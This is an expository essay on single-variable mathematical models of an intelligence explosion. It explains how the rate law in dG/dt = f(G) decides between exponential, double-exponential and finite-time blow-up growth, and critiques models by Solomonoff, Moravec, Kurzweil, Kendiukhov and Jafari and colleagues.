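# Single-variable models of an intelligence explosion: the equation dG/dt and what it can show

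## The idea of one number that feeds its own growth

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help more, so that progress accelerates. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly, whether people still do nearly all the research or machines do all of it, and whether progress keeps accelerating or peters out. Parts of this loop already exist. Ord lists AI systems that have found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code of new AI systems.

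Much of the writing on whether such a loop would run away rests on a very small piece of mathematics. Its authors treat a system's intelligence, or its power to optimise, as a single number G, and suppose that the speed at which G grows depends on how large G already is. In symbols, dG/dt = f(G). (The original authors write I, A, W, X or C where G stands here.)

### From Good's argument to an equation

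The argument behind the equation comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage and notes that many people have since questioned this conclusion.

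The argument yields only one better machine. An explosion requires the step to repeat, with the second machine designing a third and so on, but even endless repetition isn't enough. Suppose the second machine beats the first by one unit on some scale, the third beats the second by half a unit, the fourth beats the third by a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better successor, yet none is ever more than two units above the first. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the premise that rules this out the "proportionality thesis." Under this thesis, a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, so the steps don't shrink.

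To get from Good's passage to dG/dt = f(G), a modeller has to add several assumptions. Every machine needs a place on one scale, so that "better" can mean "higher G". Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks Good's claim already presupposes this, since it reads most naturally if general intelligence is an unambiguous thing that machines can have. The gain from each round of design must depend on G and on nothing else that changes. The gain must also arrive at some rate over time. Good's passage doesn't give one, and would be consistent with a machine that took a century to design its successor. Finally, the modeller has to treat the series of separate machines as a continuous rise in G.

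### Derivatives, doubling times and three savings accounts

The derivative dG/dt is the speed at which G is changing at one moment, much as a speedometer shows a car's current speed rather than its average over the trip. A differential equation relates a derivative to other quantities, in this case the level of G itself. The function f, called the rate law, gives the speed of growth at each level of G. We can trace the curve by starting from today's G, looking up the speed, letting G rise at that speed for a moment, and repeating the process from the new level.

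In the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends each payment. The friend thinks he has discovered compound interest, but his extra income stays at $500 a year however long he holds the bond, so there is no feedback loop.

If a bondholder reinvests each coupon in more bonds at the same 5 percent, the income grows in proportion to the balance, and the balance grows exponentially. The defining feature of exponential growth is a constant doubling time. At 5 percent, the balance doubles about every fourteen years, whether it starts at $10,000 or $1 million. The dollars added per year keep rising while the percentage added stays the same, which is why people disagree about whether exponential growth counts as "accelerating". Exponential growth can also be rather slow. Thorstad points out that intelligence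 growing at 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and that even a doubling every two years would take twenty years to do so.

Now suppose the interest rate rises with the balance. People who expect an intelligence explosion claim roughly this about G, that a more intelligent system improves itself by a larger percentage per year. If the rate is proportional to the balance, an account that pays 5 percent on $10,000 pays 10 percent on $20,000 and 20 percent on $40,000. The first doubling takes ten years, the second five and the third two and a half. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to twenty years, and the balance passes every finite sum before then.

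A less generous bank also starts at 5 percent but adds only five percentage points for each doubling, so it pays 10 percent at $20,000, 15 percent at $40,000 and 20 percent at $80,000. Each doubling again comes sooner than the last, after about 9.6 years, then 5.6, then 4.0, then 3.1. But these times shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit, so the balance grows faster and faster but is finite on every date.

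The table shows what happens to $10,000 under each arrangement. Interest is added continuously. In the first column, the friend's coupons pile up unspent in a drawer.

| Year | Coupons in a drawer | Fixed 5%, reinvested | Five points more per doubling | Rate in proportion to balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $15,000 | $16,500 | $20,800 | $20,000 |
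| 15 | $17,500 | $21,200 | $38,700 | $40,000 |
| 19 | $19,500 | $25,900 | $76,600 | $200,000 |
| 20 | $20,000 | $27,200 | $94,000 | no finite value |
| 30 | $25,000 | $44,800 | $2.1 million | no finite value |

Both of the last two columns show super-exponential growth, which Ord defines as growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. Only the last shows singular growth, in which the quantity passes every finite level before some finite date. Mathematicians also call this finite-time blow-up. Ord objects that a common way of writing the rate law in recent models conflates the two, so that anything faster than exponential automatically blows up. In the table, the bank whose balance never blows up is slightly ahead at year ten, and the two balances are within a few percent of each other at year fifteen, so a depositor with fifteen years of statements might not be able to tell which kind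 of growth she had.

### What "opaque" means

In the savings example, a contract fixes the interest rate in advance, but no contract fixes how fast G grows. The equation dG/dt = f(G) has no term for algorithms, chips, datasets or researchers. If G doubles, the equation is the same whether cheaper hardware or a better training method caused the doubling. G is therefore an opaque parameter, a quantity that a model uses without describing its parts or how they work. The constants in f that set the speed of growth are also opaque parameters.

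Good acknowledged this gap. In his 1965 paper, he offered a theory of how assemblies of neurons in the brain might work and guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He therefore proposed a mechanism for the first machine but not for the later growth that the equation is supposed to cover.

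In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A pile's multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fission. When the factor is above 1, the neutron count grows exponentially. Yudkowsky gives the factor for Fermi's pile as 1.0006 and its doubling time as two minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were delayed, released as fission products decayed. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who knew the figure 1.0006 but not which neutrons it covered could have been wrong about the speed by a factor of about a thousand. Fermi understood the difference, so he drew the control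 rod out by inches and shut the reaction down after twenty-eight minutes.

Yudkowsky adds that uranium atoms aren't intelligent and that he doesn't mean to argue by analogy. No one, he says, has a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine. He therefore asks for microfoundations, an economist's word for a description of the parts and causes beneath an aggregate quantity. A single-variable model doesn't include them.

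### Why nobody expects infinity

In mathematics, a curve that passes every finite level before a given date has a singularity at that date. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", including accelerating change, the arrival of superintelligence and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Only one of the nine is infinite progress in finite time, and he notes that few people, if any, find it plausible. He regrets that some people think all nine involve a mathematical infinity and so dismiss the subject as unphysical.

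In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff derived a date at which his model's research community becomes infinitely large, and commented that such infinities in science usually mean "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". In 2008 Yudkowsky reached a similar date in a thought experiment and observed that nobody can do infinite computation in finite time unless physical law is quite different from what physicists think. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in the infinity. He compares it with singularities in physics, which physicists often read as signs that some unmodelled behaviour must take over before that point.

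People who use such models think the equation might hold for a while, and that this period might matter. Solomonoff's model reached infinity about eleven years after the point where computing would be cheap enough for the model to begin. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but thought growth by a factor of at least 100 very likely within those eleven years. He thought the assumption most likely to fail first was the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing. Ord makes the more general point that a curve heading for a singularity may fit for only a short time and yet, because it climbs so steeply, fit over a huge range of capability.

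Some economists discard any growth equation that reaches infinite knowledge on a finite date. Sandberg objects that it is too much to expect a highly abstract model of a complicated process to hold for all time. He is right, and I think most modellers would agree, but this defence has a drawback.

World population shows how such a model can fail. As Thorstad recounts, population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and by some accounts it grew faster than exponentially for much of the century. A well-known 1960 model extended the curve and predicted an infinite population in 2026. It is now 2026, and the projections Thorstad cites have population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The curve described the past well enough, but its equation didn't show when it would fail. Whether "explosion" is a fair word for growth in G depends on how long the equation holds. It is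 fair if G grows ten-thousandfold in that time, even though nothing becomes infinite, but not if G only doubles.

### The line of models

Good gave an argument but no equation. Solomonoff added one in 1985, in which cheaper computers enlarge the research community that makes computers cheaper. Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) has a similar loop, in which "world knowledge" speeds up computers, which then produce more of it. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers running as software on their own chips. His 2013 paper framed the question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its thinking. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a system works on itself against recalcitrance, his term for the effort that a further unit of intelligence requires. *Modeling intelligence as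 a project-specific factor of production* restates his model. The models of the 2020s borrow their equations from the economics of research and often track the efficiency of AI systems instead of their intelligence. In 2026, Ord turned to the generation time, which is how long one cycle of improvement takes.

These writers agree far more on the form of the equation than on a forecast. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are so poor that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann get only logarithmically more done than one. In an "intelligence combustion", the world economy keeps growing exponentially and gradually shifts to a faster rate. In a full explosion, an AI system reinvests its gains on short timescales without waiting for new chip factories. With a suitable choice of f, the equation dG/dt = f(G) can produce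 a curve for any of them. This raises the questions of which assumptions make the curve look like an explosion, and whether anyone can learn anything from the curve beyond those assumptions.

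## How the rate law decides the shape of the curve

Most recent models of recursive self-improvement choose a power law for f, so that the equation becomes

dG/dt = kG^p

The constant k sets the speed of growth, and the exponent p sets how strongly that speed depends on G. With p = 1, doubling G doubles the speed. With p = 2, doubling G quadruples the speed, and with p = 0.5 it raises the speed by only 41 percent. This form is attractive because adjusting p alone can produce anything from very slow growth to an explosion.

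### Solving the power law

To solve the equation, first gather everything that involves G on one side:

dG / G^p = k dt

Then add up both sides, from the starting level G0 at time zero to the level G at time t. For any p other than 1, the result is

G^(1-p) − G0^(1-p) = (1 − p)kt

The right-hand side is a constant multiplied by time, so some power of G always changes linearly with time. If p is below 1, that power increases. With p = 0.5, for instance, the square root of G rises at a constant rate, so G grows roughly as the square of time. G never stops growing, but it is finite on every date.

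If p is above 1, the power 1 − p is negative, and the quantity that moves in a straight line is 1/G^(p-1). It moves down. A falling straight line reaches zero on a definite date, and 1/G^(p-1) can only reach zero if G becomes infinite. That gives the blow-up date:

t* = G0^(1-p) / (k(p − 1))

The case p = 1 needs separate treatment. Its solution is the exponential G = G0 e^(kt), so the logarithm of G plotted against time is a straight line.

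The table takes G0 = 1 and k = 1 per year, so every row starts at the same level and the same speed.

| p | G after 1 year | G after 5 years | G after 10 years | Years to grow a millionfold | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 999,999 | none |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.3 | 36 | 1,998 | none |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 57.7 | 1,024 | 29.8 | none |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | about 22,000 | 13.8 | none |
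| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | no finite value | 7.5 | year 10 |
| 1.5 | 4 | no finite value | no finite value | 1.998 | year 2 |
| 2 | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value | 0.999999 | year 1 |

After one year, the values of G in the rows for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by about 10%. After ten years, G is 1,024 in the 0.9 row and has no finite value in the 1.1 row.

The millionfold column is more useful to anyone who doesn't believe in infinities. If p rises from 1 to 1.1, G goes from never becoming infinite to becoming infinite in year ten, but the time it takes to grow a millionfold only falls from 13.8 years to 7.5. That is a big difference for planning, but a much less abrupt change than the words "exponential" and "singular" suggest.

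The same solution shows what happens to doubling times. The climb from any level G to 2G takes

G^(1-p) × (1 − 2^(1-p)) / (k(p − 1))

Replacing G with 2G gives the time for the next doubling. This multiplies the first factor by 2^(1-p) and leaves the rest unchanged, so each doubling takes 2^(1-p) times as long as the one before. With p = 2, each takes half as long, as in the savings account whose interest rate rose in proportion to the balance. With p = 1.1, each is only about 7 percent shorter than the last, but the doublings still can't take more than ten years in total, however many there are. The first ten take five years, the next ten two and a half, and the ten after that one and a quarter. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last.

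If g is today's proportional growth rate, kG0^(p-1), then the time left before the blow-up is 1/((p − 1)g). For something that currently grows at 5 percent a year, that is 20 years if p is 2, 40 years if p is 1.5, 200 years if p is 1.1, and 2,000 years if p is 1.01. Near the threshold of p = 1, a difference in p too small to measure moves the date by centuries.

### Speed and shape

The constant k always appears multiplied by time, so doubling it makes everything happen in half the time and leaves the curve otherwise the same. As long as k stays constant, changing its value cannot turn an exponential into a hyperbola, and a hyperbola with a tiny k still reaches infinity at a finite time.

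How alarming a growth curve is depends on k as well as p. Suppose G grows exponentially with k = 7 per year. It doubles every 36 days and grows about 1,100-fold in a year. If G instead grows hyperbolically with p = 2 and k = 0.01 per year, starting from 1, it takes fifty years to double once and becomes infinite in year 100. The exponential is more alarming, at least for the first several decades. Ord makes a similar point at the end of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If automation merely ran the human-only trajectory ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and many of the dangers with it, without any change in the shape of the curve.

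### Without the power law

Nothing in the idea of feedback requires f to be a power of G. To see what happens in general, think of G as a position on a road and f(G) as the speed at which a car passes that position. A short stretch of length dG takes dG/f(G) to cross. The time to reach any level G1 is the sum of these small times:

t(G1) = ∫ dG/f(G), taken from G0 to G1

Blow-up means that the car covers an infinitely long road in a finite time, which can happen if the time per mile shrinks quickly enough. Ord states two conditions. First, f must be positive at every level from G0 upwards, because the car never gets past a level where its speed is zero. Second, the integral from G0 to infinity must be finite, and its value is the blow-up date. This second condition is far older than any theory of AI, and mathematicians call it Osgood's condition. *Global solutions to the stochastic heat equation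 with superlinear accretive reaction term* (2024) credits Osgood with using it to characterise explosion in one-variable equations of this kind.

A weaker condition is enough for super-exponential growth. f must stay positive, and the proportional growth rate, f(G)/G, must eventually rise above every fixed level. For power laws, the two tests agree, since any p above 1 passes both. Ord complains that the two kinds of growth are conflated, and they can differ once f takes other forms.

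His main example is f = G log G. It becomes easy to solve if we follow the logarithm of G, here called L, in place of G itself. The speed of L is the proportional growth rate of G, so dG/dt = G log G turns into dL/dt = L. The logarithm grows exponentially, and G therefore grows double-exponentially:

G = G0^(e^t)

If time is measured in years and G starts at 2, G reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 3 × 10^16 after four. These values are absurdly large, but G is finite at every date. If G started at exactly 1, it would stay there, because log 1 is zero and the first condition fails. The bank account whose interest rate rose by five percentage points with each doubling grew in this way.

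If f = G (log G)^2, the equation for L = log G becomes dL/dt = L^2, which is the power law with p = 2. L therefore goes to infinity in finite time, and so does G. Starting from G = 2, this takes 1.44 years.

The doubling times show why this small change matters. Under G log G, as in that bank account, they shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which is so slow that their sum grows without limit. Under G (log G)^2, starting from 2, they take 0.72, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.07 years. These shrink roughly as the squares of the same fractions and add up to 1.44 years.

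Under G log G, each doubling of G adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas under a power law kG^p with p above 1, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor, which is 1.07 for p = 1.1 and 2 for p = 2. A modeller who uses such a power law is therefore assuming multiplication. That assumption may be right, but Good's argument gives no reason to prefer multiplying to adding, and the choice determines whether the curve has a vertical asymptote.

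No single rate law marks the border between growth that stays finite at all times and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Ord lists a series of rate laws that begins with G log G, then multiplies it by log(log G), then by log(log(log G)), and so on without end. The resulting curves are double, triple and quadruple exponentials, and none of them reaches infinity in finite time. Raising the last factor in any of these laws to a power even slightly above 1 produces a curve that does. Moravec had already found the same boundary in his own models.

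Curves with a singularity also differ greatly from one another. Ord points out that f = e^G produces a singularity, yet the curve lags behind every hyperbola until the last moment. If G starts at zero and time is measured in years, G becomes infinite after exactly one year, but one second before that it is only about 17. The hyperbola with p = 2, which starts at 1 and has the same blow-up date, is at about 32 million by then. G log G, which has no singularity, passes 10^16 in its fourth year. Knowing whether a model has a singularity is therefore not enough to know how large G gets before the model breaks.

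Economists had already named the two cases. Following earlier work by Aghion and colleagues, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* calls growth whose rate rises without bound over time a "Type I growth explosion" and growth that produces infinite output in finite time a "Type II growth explosion". Ord's description of the middle class of growth as neglected is therefore fair for models that use the simple power law, where the class doesn't exist, but less fair for growth economics as a whole.

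One objection to growth of the G log G kind is that it seems too special a case to be likely. Economists already call exponential growth a knife-edge because it needs p to be exactly 1, and G log G growth would be an even narrower case next to it. Ord replies that this argument assumes what is in question, that f is a power law whose only unknown is p. He also suggests how the logarithm could arise. Let G be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of how many there are, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. The total is then kG log G. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist best known for predicting a technological singularity, had justified the same form in the same way, and he preferred it because he couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

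The story is plausible, but growth can drop out of this zone if ideas get even slightly harder to find as research goes on. Ord concedes this, and says that on its own the zone would be little more than a footnote. His stronger reason for expecting such growth is that real improvement comes in discrete steps, which a differential equation leaves out.

### Why a measured exponent above 1 isn't enough

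Ord uses a simple example to show how easily the power law can mislead people. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. The growth rate is rising, so growth is faster than exponential. Anyone who considers only the power law will conclude that p is above 1 and that a singularity is coming.

That person would estimate p at about 3.2, because the growth rate rises by half between the second month and the third while the level rises by a fifth. Using that p and the 30 percent growth rate in the formula for the blow-up date, they would predict that G becomes infinite about a month and a half after the start of the third month. If the growth rate in fact keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, G on that date is about twice its original level.

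G goes on to grow very fast, but it always stays finite. Ord gives its path as e^(0.05t^2), with t in months, which treats the percentages as continuous rates and makes G grow by a factor of about 1,340 in a year. If the percentages compound once a month, as most people would read them, the factor is about 310. In Ord's version, dG/dt is proportional to G times the square root of log G, which grows more slowly than G log G.

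The implied exponent in this example starts at about 8, falls to 3.2 and then 2.1, and is about 1.1 by the end of the year, so it is above 1 the whole time. The local exponent of f = G log G is 1 + 1/log G, which is 1.14 when G is a thousand and 1.07 when G is a million. It is greater than 1 at every G above 1, yet there is no singularity. So even finding p above 1 at every measured level of G wouldn't establish blow-up, because blow-up doesn't occur if p falls toward 1 too fast.

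This is because the blow-up condition covers every level of G up to infinity. Any measured stretch runs between two finite levels and took a finite time to cross, so whether the whole integral is finite depends entirely on the levels above it, where there are no data.

This works in both directions. Imagine that G rises by one unit a year from 1 until it reaches 10, and that from then on f = G^2/100. For nine years an observer measures an exponent of zero, the dullest growth there is, and ten years later G is infinite. Or imagine that f = G^2 until G reaches 10, and that f = 10G from there on. The observer measures p = 2 without any error at all and predicts a blow-up at the end of year one. What happens is exponential growth with a doubling time of 25 days. (That observer has been wrong about the mathematics and quite right to be worried.)

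Ord still thinks a local exponent above 1 is limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is limited evidence against. He recommends watching how the exponent changes as G rises. This seems right, since in the monthly example the fall from 8 to 1.1 is much more informative than the fact that every value is above 1. Ord also notes that small wobbles in f don't usually change the type of growth unless they push f down to zero at some point.

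### Two papers that prove theorems about blow-up

Two papers try to derive results about AI from this mathematics. The first, *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020), divides history into two phases. While people do the engineering, the relative growth rate of G is proportional to human intelligence, which is constant, so G grows exponentially. Once G reaches the human level, AI takes over the engineering. The relative growth rate is then proportional to G, so the rate law becomes dG/dt = kG^2.

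Kendiukhov then puts numbers into the model. He measures G by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months. He estimates that the human brain is 100 times ahead, based on a comparison of computers of the time with a median estimate of the brain's processing speed. Closing that gap would take about 10 years. The p = 2 formula gives another 2.2 years from there to the singularity, which would therefore arrive about 12 years after 2019. Kendiukhov calls this an illustration and a lower bound.

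He also says that the model's main advantage is its "robustness to the assumptions". This is true of one assumption, the size of the gap between brain and computer. If he has misjudged it by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than five years, because exponential growth covers a factor of ten in that time. This robustness is useful because the estimates of the brain's speed that he cites span more than eleven factors of ten. An error that large would still move the date by half a century.

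If we change only the exponent p and keep everything else in the model the same, including a growth rate of 46 percent a year at the moment AI takes over, the second phase lasts 2.2 years with p = 2, about 4 years with p = 1.5, about 22 with p = 1.1 and about 216 with p = 1.01. If the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, there is no singularity, as Kendiukhov himself shows. Data from the first phase can't help to choose among these, because the engineer's intelligence didn't vary during it. Kendiukhov acknowledges this too, noting that some value of k will fit the current trend whatever level one assigns to human intelligence. The results for the second phase therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption that p = 2, and the paper has no evidence for it.

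An exponent above 1 can come from two ordinary feedbacks that reinforce each other. Suppose the economy and AI each grow at a rate proportional to the product of the two. Neither has an exponent above 1 on its own, and no engineer gets any smarter, but together they behave like a single quantity with p = 2, which reaches infinity in finite time.

Kendiukhov also adds random shocks whose size grows as G^2. In one set of simulations, the explosion came anywhere between period 25 and period 200, and some runs ended at period 200 without one. Without the shocks, he gives 25 periods, while the exact formula gives 20 if G starts at 1. A simulation that moves one whole period at a time would produce about that five-period delay, and its G would still be below 10 at period 20, when the formula makes G infinite.

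He concludes that large enough shocks may delay or prevent the explosion. Other mathematicians have proved similar results. *Stochastic Population Dynamics Driven by Levy Noise* (2011) proves that random noise suppresses explosion in a class of population models. *Global solutions to the stochastic heat equation with superlinear accretive reaction term* shows that strong enough noise can suppress explosion in a heat equation even where Osgood's condition predicts it.

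But with a single variable, whether noise prevents explosion depends on the mathematical convention used for the noise. The difference shows up in 1/G, which reaches zero when G becomes infinite. Under the Stratonovich convention, each random kick scales with the average of G before and after it. Then 1/G drifts steadily down with kicks of constant size, and it is certain to hit zero. Under the Itô convention, which Kendiukhov uses, the kick scales with G as it was just before. This adds an upward push on 1/G that strengthens near zero, so 1/G never gets there. The explosions in his simulations must then be large finite surges or effects of the step size, and he does say that they aren't mathematically infinite. *Non-explosion by Stratonovich noise for ODEs* (2020) proves that suitable Stratonovich noise can prevent explosion too, but only in two or more dimensions, and a single-variable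 model has one. With the same k and the same amount of noise, explosion is thus either certain or impossible depending on the convention, and nobody has tried to justify the choice from the way AI research proceeds.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) look for conditions that a company or regulator could check against records of power, bandwidth and benchmark scores. They use inequalities, so nobody needs to know f exactly. If the speed of growth stays at or above some aG^p, with a positive and p greater than 1, G blows up at least as soon as it would under that power law. If the speed stays at or below a positive function of G whose reciprocal has an infinite integral as G goes to infinity, G can't blow up in finite time.

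These comparisons are sound and standard, but the paper's use of them has problems. The first theorem requires fast growth only above some threshold and assumes nothing about growth below it. G might therefore never reach the threshold, and the predicted blow-up would not happen. The formula for a start below the threshold also gives a negative waiting time. With p = 2, a = 1, a start at 1 and a threshold at 2, it puts the latest possible blow-up half a time unit before the start. Assuming that G reaches the threshold, and measuring the waiting time from that moment, fixes both problems.

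The claim about power limits matters more, because a reader might act on it. Jafari and colleagues say that physical ceilings on power, memory and bandwidth can by themselves guarantee that there is no runaway. In their theorem, though, the speed of growth is at most a function of G multiplied by a term for the available resources, and the guarantee holds only if that function of G already fails the blow-up test. A cap on power only limits the resource term, which corresponds to k. If the function of G is G^2, halving the power doubles the waiting time but does not prevent the blow-up.

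One of the paper's worked cases errs in the opposite direction. Capital grows hyperbolically, becoming infinite on a certain date, and it pays for computing, so k, the multiplier on AI progress, becomes infinite too. The paper concludes that G stays finite as long as p is no more than 1, but this fails at p = 1. The logarithm of G then rises by the accumulated total of k, which by the paper's own calculation is infinite by that date, so G becomes infinite as well. The exponent p alone determines whether there is a singularity only when k is constant, because a k that becomes infinite can produce one even when p is no more than 1.

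They define G from benchmark errors, measured against the lowest possible error on each task, and say that all their later statements use this scale. A system that makes no avoidable errors gets the top score, which is finite. G therefore can't go to infinity on this scale, and the condition in their first theorem can't hold at every level. Their definition of a singularity also includes a second case, in which the speed becomes infinite at a finite level, and the scale doesn't rule out that case.

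Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate the local exponent over a rolling window and test whether it exceeds 1. They would certify that no singularity will occur if the test fails to show this over a long enough period and growth also stays under a ceiling whose integral has no limit. The second condition would be sufficient by itself, but no rolling window can check it because it concerns levels of G that no system has reached. They break p down into a sum of exponents for algorithms, computing, data and energy, which is a sensible way to organise the question, but they give no measured value for the total.

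## Where the rate law comes from

In the best-known models, the exponent p follows from a description of how research improves computers and how better computers do more research. Solomonoff, Moravec, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all got p = 2, at least in the versions that explode, and for nearly the same reason. They assumed that a given amount of research improves the technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. Growth economists dropped that assumption, and in their models p can be above or below 1.

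### A research community that buys more of itself

Solomonoff built his 1985 model from two quantities. G is the size of the community that does computer science, people and machines together, and it starts at 1, the size of the human community. The other quantity, x, is the computing power that a dollar buys, and it also starts at 1. Someone spends money on research machines at a steady rate R, so the community grows at the speed

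dG/dt = Rx

In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff credited this to the community's work, so twice as many scientists would halve the cost in half the time. The proportional growth rate of x is therefore proportional to G:

d(ln x)/dt = AG

Here A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 per year, which gives the four-year halving when G is 1.

A community twice the original size halves the cost of computing in two years. At four times the original size it takes one year, and at eight times, half a year. If the community doubled each time the cost halved, all the halvings after the first would take no more than four years in total, however many there were.

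The equations themselves are less tidy, because the community has to buy its new members. To combine them, write the second as dx/dt = AGx and multiply both sides by R. On the right, Rx is just dG/dt, so R dx/dt = AG dG/dt. Now both sides are derivatives, of Rx on the left and of AG²/2 on the right, so these two quantities always rise by the same amount. Rx starts at R and AG²/2 starts at A/2, which gives

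dG/dt = A(G² − 1)/2 + R

At the start, G² − 1 is zero, and the budget R alone limits how fast the community grows. Once G is large, the G² term dominates, and the rate law becomes a power law with p = 2.

Solomonoff gave the time to blow-up as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg repeats these figures. The exact integral gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so the published times are five to seven weeks too long, but this doesn't affect the argument.

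R = 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much computing as the whole human community has. In Solomonoff's example, machines to match that community cost $100 million and the budget is $10 million a year, so R is 0.1. The budget has little effect on the date, since spending a hundred times as much shortens the wait by a factor of less than five.

With R = 0.1, the community doubles in 5.3 years and reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9. In the roughly one year between the last two dates, the cost of computing falls a hundredfold, which would have taken more than 26 years at the 1985 pace. Solomonoff credited past progress to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes through transistors to integrated circuits. To follow his curve to a hundredfold growth, the community would have to go through a quarter of a century of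 such changes in its last year.

The explosion comes from the G in the second equation. If the cost of computing kept halving every four years regardless of who did the research, x and G would both grow exponentially, and there would be no blow-up date. Solomonoff had a good reason to include G, since more researchers presumably find things faster. But he didn't account for discoveries becoming harder to make. In his model, the original community needs four years to halve the cost of computing, whether it is the first halving or the fiftieth.

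### Whether discoveries add or multiply

Moravec began his 1999 note with the same assumption in another form. He wrote W for "world knowledge" and V for the speed of computers, and supposed that each unit of knowledge multiplies the speed by a fixed factor:

V = exp(W)

If a constant number of people work unaided, knowledge W rises at a constant rate and computer speed V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long trend of regular doublings in computing power. If computers do all the work instead, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, so dW/dt = V in suitable units. Because V depends exponentially on W, its proportional growth rate equals dW/dt. That rate is therefore V, which gives dV/dt = V². With speed as G, this is again the hyperbola with p = 2.

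Moravec had independent innovations in mind. An algorithm might get the same result with half the computation, a new processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a new circuit technology might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, the three would make a computer eight times as fast. He then called the assumption "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge may take more and more computing.

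So he weakened the link between W and V. The model still produced a singularity when V was the exponential of the square root of W, or even of its fourth root. When V was proportional to W, so that each discovery adds a fixed amount of speed, growth was exponential and there was no singularity.

But additive discoveries can explode too. Moravec supposed that knowledge raises the power of each computer in proportion to W, and that the number of computers also rises in proportion to W. Total computing power is then W². With people still contributing at a constant rate of 1, knowledge follows

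dW/dt = 1 + W²

The solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2. The human contribution starts growth when W is zero and computers contribute nothing, but the squared term causes the explosion. Neither of the two effects that produce the square would cause an explosion alone. The result surprised Moravec, who had expected no explosion in the region between V = W and V = W².

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) replaced knowledge, computers and people with a single quantity whose growth rate is its own value raised to a power p. The mathematics is cleaner and gives the right answer for every p, but the equations no longer give any reason for p to be above 1.

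In a discussion with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds" that the growth rate of knowledge should be proportional to a power of knowledge greater than 1. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, starts from the additive link, in which computing power is proportional to knowledge. Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so both grow exponentially. Kurzweil called this conservative, for the same reason that had first led Moravec to the exponential link.

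Kurzweil thought the data showed faster than exponential growth. By his count, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by 2005. To match this, he added a third quantity to his model, the resources that society devotes to computation, and let it grow exponentially over time. Knowledge then grows as a double exponential, without a singularity. However, the equation no longer has the form dG/dt = f(G), because the speed depends on the date as well as on G, so two societies with the same knowledge in different years would advance at different speeds.

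Sandberg questions the assumption that resources depend only on time, since better technology makes a society richer and lets it spend more on computers. He says that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would produce a singularity in finite time. This is true if resources rise as any positive power of knowledge, even the tenth root, but not if they rise only with its logarithm. In that case, knowledge would grow double-exponentially but remain finite at every date.

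Kurzweil also derived the double exponential from a network argument, in which each member benefits in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size. He therefore valued a network of n members at n log n, arguing against Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, who had valued it at n². If the speed of discovery follows the value of the network, Metcalfe's formula gives p = 2 and a singularity, while Kurzweil's gives a double exponential with no singularity. Whether knowledge becomes infinite in the model then depends on how much each member gains as the network grows.

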